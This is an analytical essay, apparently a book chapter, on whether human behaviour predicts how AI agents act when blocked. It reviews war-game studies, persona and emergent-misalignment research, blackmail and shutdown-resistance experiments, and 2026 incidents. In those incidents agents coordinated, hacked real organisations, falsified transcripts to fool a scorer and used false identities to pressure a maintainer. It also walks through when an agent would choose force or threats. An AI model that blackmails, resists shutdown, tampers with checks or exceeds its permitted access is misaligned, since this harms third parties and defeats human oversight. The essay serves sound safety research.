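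In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. The models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, and none ever chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when the game had no fixed end but escalated much further when there was a deadline, possibly because nobody can retaliate after the last turn. Payne's results don't show whether capability made the models more or less aggressive, because they were playing a role and he didn't compare weaker and stronger versions of the same model.

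### Cheaper force, better alternatives and less need for people

Capability affects an agent's choice in three ways, and they don't all favour force.

Force becomes cheaper. An agent that can plan well and control many machines is more likely to win, and it loses less in winning.

Greater capability also improves the alternatives to force. A more capable agent may be able to finish its project before Thursday, make a better case for an extension or tell a more convincing lie. Some of these are still bad for the manager, but none are violent.

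Finally, the agent may need people less. Today's software agents need people to supply electricity, repair machines and pay the bills. If the agent locks the manager out of the building, it may still be running on Friday, but probably not for long after that. An agent that could run its own power station and repair its own hardware would have less to lose by turning people against it.

To see how these effects interact, suppose success is worth 1. The value of force is then its chance of success, minus the direct losses from using it and the value of any human help the agent would no longer get. The figures below are invented.

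| Agent | Value of force | Value of the best alternative | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.5 | 0.4 | Alternative |
| Moderately capable | 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.7 | Alternative |
| Very capable, but needs people | 0.99 − 0.01 − 0.3 = 0.68 | 0.95 | Alternative |
| Very capable and doesn't need people | 0.99 − 0.01 − 0 = 0.98 | 0.95 | Force |

In this example, the agent chooses force only once it no longer needs people. Making force easier isn't enough on its own. Even when the agent doesn't need people, force is worth only 0.03 more than the alternative, so the agent wouldn't use it if it counted the harm to others as a loss of 0.05. It also wouldn't use force if it had a peaceful alternative worth 0.99.

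Threats can become attractive at a lower level of capability than force, because an agent that makes a successful threat doesn't have to carry it out. A moderately capable agent might lose too much by attacking the people it depends on, but it could still get concessions by threatening a manager who isn't sure it would hold back.

Developers can check how much an agent depends on people, even though they can't easily measure its scruples. They can find out whether it has its own money, can rent computers without anyone's approval, and would still be running a month after the last person stopped helping it.

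## Does learning from human text make human behaviour a better guide?

Most of the arguments so far have been about an agent that inherited nothing from people. Today's software agents run on language models, which learn from vast amounts of text written by people. Bostrom accepted human behaviour as direct evidence about a copied human brain, because the copy would keep the causes of the behaviour. A language model may pick up some human habits from human writing, even though it doesn't copy a brain. If so, human lies and threats are better evidence about a language model than about a chess program that taught itself.

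### From predicting text to finishing tasks

Training begins with prediction. Developers collect a huge number of books, websites and computer programs, and have the model give a probability for each possible next word in a passage. They then adjust the model so that the word that really came next becomes more probable. The usual penalty for each word is

−log<sub>2</sub> *p*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. A model that gave it 1/8 gets a penalty of 3, and one that gave it 1/2 gets a penalty of 1. The result of this stage is a base model, which can continue almost any text.

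Suppose a story says that a manager plans to dismiss an employee on Thursday. To predict the next sentence, a model has to learn what people in the employee's position do, which includes asking to keep the job, lying and threatening. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a similar example from Anthropic, the AI company where the three work. A base model was given the start of a story in which Linda wants a reference from David, a former colleague who secretly wants the same job. The model continued the story by having David write her a lukewarm reference. Nobody had to teach it this tactic, because human writing contains many examples of it.

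Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. For example, the model might try to repair a program many times, and training makes the steps in its successful attempts more likely. The reward depends on whether the program works, regardless of whether a human would have repaired it that way.

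Training a model to predict human text makes it more likely to use human methods. Training it on tasks then favours whatever methods earn the reward. These can be human methods too, since a lie that often works for people may also work for a model.

Even a perfect predictor of text would reproduce what people write, which differs from what they do. Police files and histories overrepresent violence, and novels probably do so even more, since few people would buy a thriller in which a simple request solves the problem. But the training text also contains millions of polite emails. Whether a base model produces a threat or a request therefore probably depends on whether it is continuing a thriller or office correspondence.

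### Models as players of characters

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed describing a chatbot as playing a character. They used the game of twenty questions to show how playing a character differs from being one. A person who says "I'm thinking of an object" has usually chosen one, but a model may not have. If it generates its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

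They also pointed out that playing a role can have real effects. A model with no survival instinct might still play a character who fears being switched off. If the model has an email account, the character's threats will reach real people. The manager would have little reason to care whether the agent that blackmailed him was only playing a role.

Marks and colleagues develop this idea into the persona selection model. On this view, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend predicting how a training example will change the Assistant by asking what sort of character would give the answer in that example.

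Suppose the model could be playing a conscientious programmer, with probability 0.9, or a saboteur, with probability 0.1. A conscientious programmer would add a security hole without being asked 1 per cent of the time, and a saboteur would do it 50 per cent of the time. If developers train the model on an example with such a hole, and the training works like evidence about the character, the probability of the saboteur becomes

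(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on computer security, both characters would have written it, so the example would not help distinguish them and the probability would stay at 0.1.

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour more widely, but doesn't always. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm or rule humans. This wider change did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code. Learning to write insecure code would not, by itself, explain the change.

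Marks and colleagues describe later research on GPT-4o's internal activity after similar training. The researchers found a pattern that also appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers worse, and suppressing it made them better. Other behaviour is harder to explain as a useful result of training. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

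Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. They compare two extreme views. In the first, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. In the second, the model has alien goals and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. One of their experiments fits neither view neatly. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. The model completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and with the other result 1 per cent of the time. In many variations of the test, the base model gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected the user's message, which the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.

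Even if the persona view is right, a forecaster still has to decide which humans to compare the agent with. A model that learned from human text could play a loyal secretary or a swindler, so the right comparison depends on which character its training has selected and whether a threat of shutdown would bring out a different one.

### When the text is about AI

The characters in the training text include machines, and many of these machines murder people. When Marks and colleagues wrote the start of an answer for Claude Opus 4, with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with the goal of making paperclips. The researchers think it very unlikely that any part of Claude's training rewarded an interest in paperclips. Making paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI risk, so the model probably took the goal from there.

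That shows a model can repeat a story about AI, but not that such stories change how it behaves. Studies that train models on new text are a better test. In one that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many descriptions of an assistant, called Pangolin, that answers in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training included no examples of it doing so.

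In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents about cheating. Some documents said that Claude exploits flaws in its reward, and others said that it does not. None of them demonstrated cheating, but a model trained on the first kind flattered users more and sometimes tampered with the tests meant to check its work. Ordinary assistant training afterwards removed the most serious behaviour.

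For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained several fairly small models to predict text, varying how much of it described AI systems behaving badly or well. Models given more text about bad behaviour chose harmful actions more often in tests, while more text about good behaviour reduced the rate of harmful choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

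The evidence that such text matters is fairly good, though the models in the last experiment were much smaller than commercial ones, and the tests mostly asked them to choose between written options. The effect complicates forecasting, because a widely read prediction that AI agents will blackmail their managers can become training text for the next generation of agents. But Marks and colleagues want to use the same effect to make models safer, by adding stories to the training text about admirable AI systems that are comfortable with being switched off. Human characters are a poor source for that attitude because few of them are content to die.

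### Moral understanding and moral conduct

Models that learn from human text also learn what people think is right. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that this removes some older worries. An agent that understands ordinary language doesn't need its goal written as a crude formula, and it can see that someone who asks for a cure for cancer doesn't want it regardless of the harm.

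Thorstad makes the same argument with GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours to speed up cancer research. He also discusses an older agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. GPT-4o rejected that strategy too, explaining that the game gave points for chests. Thorstad thinks a system that has learned from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake.

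Other evidence supports the claim that models understand morality, at least well enough to talk about it. In a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Danica Dillion and colleagues had Americans compare GPT-4o's moral advice with that of a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times*. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral and more thoughtful.

But models can differ from people even in what they say. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave models and a sample of Americans the same dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. Cheung and colleagues traced these biases to the training that turns base models into chatbots,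 so the feedback stage apparently made the models less like people.

Thorstad's argument also depends on the model acting on its reasons, and a refusal in conversation is weak evidence that it would. For *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (2024), Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues wrote 100 harmful requests and found that models which refused as chatbots often complied when they could control a web browser. When people reworded the requests to get around refusals, an agent based on GPT-4o, the model Thorstad questioned, attempted 98 of the 100.

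Some of those requests came from users who wanted the harm, so the experiment shows obedience more than an agent pursuing its own goal by bad means. Two other cases are closer to the latter. In METR's test, o3 cheated on a programming task although it could say that users didn't want this. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise a business's profits, and it agreed with competing sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs.

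Businesspeople have used both methods for centuries, and many of them could explain why price-fixing is wrong. An agent that inherits human moral understanding may therefore also inherit the human tendency to act against it. Even if the software agent knows that forging an email from a client is wrong and can say why, the manager would still need to see how it behaves when a forgery would help.

### Models and people in simulated crises

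War games allow some comparison of conduct, because players choose from a list of actions ranging from talking to large-scale violence. But the human experts who play them are also pretending.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models by having eight copies of each run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. The copies chose from 27 actions, such as a trade agreement, a cyberattack or a nuclear strike. The researchers did not tell the models they were in a simulation. All five escalated in some form, even when the game began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), escalation rose at first in every scenario and then followed no predictable pattern.

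One of the five was a base version of GPT-4 with no feedback training, and it was the most violent. This suggests that the violence came from the prediction stage and that feedback reduced it. But Rivera and colleagues had expected the base model to answer less precisely, and they had to give it less information about earlier turns, so the lack of feedback training may not be the only reason it was more violent. The study also had no human players.

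In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where Chinese militia boats faced an American carrier group. The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate similar teams playing the same game. The game offered 21 actions over two moves, and the researchers compared how often people and models chose each action.

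| Model | Actions, out of 21, chosen about as often as by the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 9 |

"About as often" here means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, which is weaker than showing equal rates. The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions, but they were not consistently more aggressive. GPT-3.5 was more willing than the other two to fire on Chinese boats. All three were more likely than the experts to order their forces to hold fire unless fired upon, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o also relied more on a new AI weapon to pick targets.

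The models were worst at reproducing the differences between people. Lamparth and colleagues told them that all the players were pacifists, or that all were aggressive sociopaths, and found no significant change in the decisions. When the models wrote the teams' discussions, the players hardly ever disagreed. A real team's choice may depend on one stubborn member, so a model can match the average choice of many teams and still be a poor guide to any one team.

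### Nuclear threats and nuclear use

The most violent results come from Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the nuclear-crisis study in which no model ever gave in. Three models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match what they had announced. An accident sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one.

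| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened an all-out nuclear attack | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose it once. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but at the middle levels of escalation, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had said they would be.

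No humans played this game. Payne compares the models with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained leaders in 1962. He admits that 80 years without nuclear use could partly be luck.

The rules also explain some of the violence. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. A human who wanted to win, or to play that leader convincingly, might have escalated too.

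*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less use of nuclear weapons. The study gave eight models single questions, with no opponent and nothing to win. Across 76 crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of its answers. Both studies tested GPT-5.2.

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon. If it did so with probability 0.02 on each of 16 turns, which is about the average length of Payne's games, the chance of at least one use would be

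1 − 0.98<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.28

GPT-5.2's figure was 64 per cent, so the number of turns explains only part of the difference. The rest probably comes from the rewards for escalating, the deadlines and an opponent that was also escalating.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and in 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference fits the view that models play characters, though some of it may reflect the countries' real policies. The study has no human answers for comparison.

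These games do not reliably show whether models are more violent than people. The only one with human players used models from 2023 and 2024, which were more cautious than people in some ways and more aggressive in others. The games are better evidence that models inherit the human range of methods, including bluffs and threats, and that the situation and the assigned role strongly affect which methods they use.

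### Judging a model as if it were a person

Someone who watches a colleague solve a hard equation will reasonably trust her to do simple addition. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan tested whether people judge language models the same way in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed participants how a person or a model had answered one question, then asked whether the same person or model would get another question right. They collected almost 19,000 judgments across 79 kinds of task.

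Participants were fairly good at predicting other people and much worse at predicting models. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its good answers had led them to trust it on questions it got wrong.

In *Human Learning about AI* (2025), Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that people make a related error. People took a model's failure at a task that humans find easy as strong evidence that it was generally incompetent, and its success at a task that humans find hard as strong evidence that it was generally able, though neither conclusion necessarily follows for a machine.

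*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) tested whether models can use the concepts they can explain. Models defined concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time but often failed to apply them. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

A person who can explain a rhyme scheme can nearly always produce a rhyme, so teachers can test understanding with a few questions. Thorstad relies on a similar connection between explaining a moral reason and following it when questioning GPT-4o. That connection is weak even in humans, and nobody has shown that it is as strong in models.

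### Does reinforcement learning lead away from human methods?

Companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning in 2025, and some of the results look less human. Daya Guo and colleagues at the company DeepSeek trained a base model by rewarding it mainly for correct answers, without first showing it human examples of how to reason (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent. It learned to check its work and start again, as people do, but it also mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning. When the researchers rewarded it for keeping to one language, its performance fell slightly.

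OpenAI's o3 shows a similar drift. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Bronson Schoen and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3's private reasoning used ordinary words such as "vantage" and "overshadow" in ways readers struggled to interpret.

Strange wording doesn't prove that a model's method is new. Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had hundreds. A base model that solves a problem in only 2 per cent of its attempts has a more than 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256. Reinforcement learning had mostly made such rare solutions common. If that is typical, an agent's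 methods still come from its base model, and so largely from human text, although training may select methods that people rarely use.

This pattern doesn't always hold. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia continued the training for much longer, and their model solved some problems that its base model never solved in any number of attempts. Marks and colleagues also cite conflicting studies. In one, models struggled to learn codes that were rare in their original training text, while in another, small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

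Reinforcement learning can also push a model towards a recognisably human kind of bad character. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on those tasks. It learned to cheat, and then behaved worse in other ways, including trying to sabotage research on AI safety. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, the model still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. The persona view predicts this, because someone who cheats with permission need not be dishonest.

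Marks and colleagues say they did not find that the persona view became less useful during 2025, despite the additional reinforcement learning. This is an impression, not a measurement, from people who work closely with one company's models. They expect the view to become less useful if developers train models for work that no human character does, such as running hundreds of distant factories directly from sensor readings.

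Human behaviour is therefore likely to be a better guide to an agent that negotiates by email with its manager than to one that controls a power grid. The email agent can draw on many examples of people writing to their managers, and its reward depends partly on how people react. The power-grid agent may have learned most of its methods from rewards, in situations that nobody has written about.

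## What have AI agents done when something blocked their task?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put language models in nearly the same position as the software agent. The models handled a company's email, which revealed that a manager planned to replace them. In 2026, agents running on newer models broke into the systems of real organisations while trying to complete tests. Because nobody had planned these break-ins, their causes are harder to identify than the causes of the models' behaviour in the 2025 experiments, which used invented situations but had controls.

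### Blackmail in an invented company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In the main version of the test, each model had a goal, such as helping American industry compete, and an email account at an invented firm. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to shut the model down at five o'clock and replace it. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

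| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (adapted story) | 12% |
| o3 (adapted story) | 9% |
| o4-mini (adapted story) | 1% |

Lynch and colleagues adapted the story for the last three models, partly because o3 and o4-mini had often misunderstood the original, so those three figures are not strictly comparable with the rest.

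As a control, the researchers removed the goal and had the executive praise the model and promise to keep it. No model blackmailed him. In other runs, they told the models not to engage in harmful behaviour, which reduced it but did not eliminate it. Anthropic's summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and not to confusion.

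The strategy doesn't always make sense, though. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, describes an earlier version of the test. In some runs, the emails said that the replacement would share Claude Opus 4's values and be more capable. Opus 4 still turned to blackmail in 84 per cent of those runs. By Bostrom's reasoning, an agent has little need to survive if its successor will do the same work better. Opus 4 may have distrusted the emails, or it may have acted as a threatened character would in a story.

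That second possibility is the basis of the main criticism of the experiment. Lynch and colleagues admit that putting the affair and the shutdown side by side may have prompted the model to use the affair, much as a gun shown in the first act of a play leads the audience to expect someone to fire it. On the persona view, a model given a scenario that reads like a thriller will continue it as one. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, which had weak controls and relied too much on striking anecdotes.

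Lynch and colleagues tried to check whether Opus 4 was acting this way only because it thought it was being tested, by asking it to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it isn't decisive, because what a model says about its situation may differ from what drives its behaviour.

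The test's designers also limited Opus 4 to blackmail or accepting its replacement because, according to the system card, it preferred to plead with decision-makers when it could. Francesca Gomez reran the scenario with ten models in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Without countermeasures, they blackmailed the executive in 38.7 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 1.2 per cent when they could report the problem through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. The models turned to threats mostly when they had no better way to settle the dispute, like the drug dealer who can't take a debtor to court.

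In the most extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Lynch and colleagues call this scenario extremely contrived, and when Anthropic published the results, it knew of no cases of such behaviour in real use.

Later Claude models behaved much better in these tests, but they also detected more often that they were being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model misbehaved very little and often remarked that the situation looked staged. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with detecting a test, misbehaviour rose in some tests. Part of the improvement may therefore depend on the model detecting that it is being tested.

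### Shutdown during a mathematics task

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a plainer test in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). The models worked through simple mathematics problems until a message warned them that asking for the next problem would start a program that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains. The models that resisted did so by disabling the program.

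In Palisade's first results, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it. With an explicit instruction, o3 resisted in 7 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1, while models from Anthropic, Google and xAI always complied. The full study covered 13 models, and the highest rate of resistance under any wording was 97 per cent. Resistance also depended on whether the instructions suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

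Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been told to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown, but not which took priority. When the researchers told them that the shutdown did, the resistance disappeared. Schlatter and colleagues later found that some models still resisted under clear instructions. Oddly, the models obeyed less often when the instruction came from the developer's standing instructions than when it came from the user.

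*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that, with one model set aside, most of Palisade's results could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. That seems right for 2025, but the experiment still matters for the manager's case because a few models disabled a shutdown to finish unimportant work. A strong habit of finishing tasks would be enough to explain their behaviour.

### The attack on Hugging Face

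In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a "flag", a string of characters that proved it had succeeded. Some tasks were impossible, which the designers had not intended.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found when they examined the transcripts at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some agents with impossible tasks found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face.

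Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained properly. From then on, they worked mostly on getting past this expected check. They tried to replace the target software with an easier version, falsify their own records and learn how the scorer worked. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer.

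This differs from the first account of the motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. It also quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. METR found that many of the agents were already sure their tasks were impossible, so a list of proper solutions would have been of limited use to them.

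As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to defeat, a scorer that read the transcripts, so the flags would have been enough. An outsider who knew the agents' goal and the real rules would have predicted quick, quiet cheating, but the agents attacked another company because they misunderstood the rules.

At most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched joined the attack, but most of the others never found the message board. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought the research would help everyone on the board and because they tended to help their "peers". At least one agent refused, judging the activity malicious.

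Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task but could produce information for the group. Other agents recruited for this work, sometimes applying considerable pressure. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsified entries. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a human.

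METR's researchers had six days and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. The researchers did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop, and said the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier.

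### False identities in a British test

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Its staff had been testing seven models on simulated computer networks, with internet access so that the agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

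| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 probably chose this course independently less often than the percentages suggest. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort.

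In that effort, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

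The obstacle was again a hard task, and a mistake in the instructions sometimes made it harder. In some runs the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed without leaving the permitted area. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake doesn't explain all the behaviour. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task.

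The rules were also incomplete. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not say how they could use the internet. A human security tester would probably know without being told not to invent people to bully a stranger. It remains uncertain whether the agent understood that the maintainer was a stranger outside the exercise. AISI called its early evidence mixed. In October, it published a further inquiry with "alignment failures" in the title.

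### Break-ins by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. These cases involved six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth case that the search had missed.

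In each test, Claude had to find a hidden flag on an invented target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake gave it access. The models responded to difficulties in different ways.

When Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the invented company it was meant to attack, it found a real company with the same name and attacked that instead. In all four runs, it recognised that the company's systems were real but continued. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised that the company was not part of the exercise.

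Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then concluded, wrongly, that the internet was a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

Anthropic first called these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed. In a later assessment, it changed its mind and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude claimed to believe. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding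 context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever would let them continue, and that they pursued the task recklessly. It found no goal beyond the task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. The research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it looked, because the model usually continued the attack when researchers reran that part of the transcript.

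### Do more capable agents do this more often?

AISI tested OpenAI models in a simulation with imitation software maintainers, so that no real person could be harmed. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

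Astra is a good deal more capable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the company that built the faulty Claude tests, reports that Astra solved 63 per cent of its easy hacking challenges and Sol 14 per cent. That matters because an agent completes an attack only if it both tries and succeeds. Suppose both models had tried in 45 per cent of AISI's runs and had succeeded as often as on Irregular's easy challenges:

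Sol: 0.45 × 0.14 ≈ 6.3 per cent

Astra: 0.45 × 0.63 ≈ 28.4 per cent

These results are close to AISI's, although in this example Astra is no more willing than Sol. The 45 per cent is invented and the challenges were different, so in AISI's tests Astra may well have tried more often too. But we can't tell from completed attacks alone whether a model was more willing or more skilled.

The models also differ in training, and other tests give the opposite ranking. OpenAI says that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic office work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, gives figures from one of OpenAI's simulations. Astra received 34 serious warnings across 54,218 tasks, about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. But Astra searched for other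 people's passwords and keys more often than Sol did.

Anthropic's models don't show a simple rise either. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models always said first, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to what they would do to a real company.

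In the 2025 blackmail test, by contrast, Opus 4 behaved better when it said that it was in a test. The difference may come from what each test permits. An employee who suspects that someone is testing her honesty has a reason to be honest, while someone who believes that nothing in a hacking exercise is real has no reason to hold back.

### Test conditions and missing safeguards

All the 2026 cases above come from security tests in which someone had told the agents to break into something. An agent with that instruction is much more likely to break in somewhere else than an agent asked to write a report. Many of the tasks were also impossible or badly specified, and some of the agents had nobody to tell, whereas an employee could tell her manager. Anthropic's fourth case began when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task and could not.

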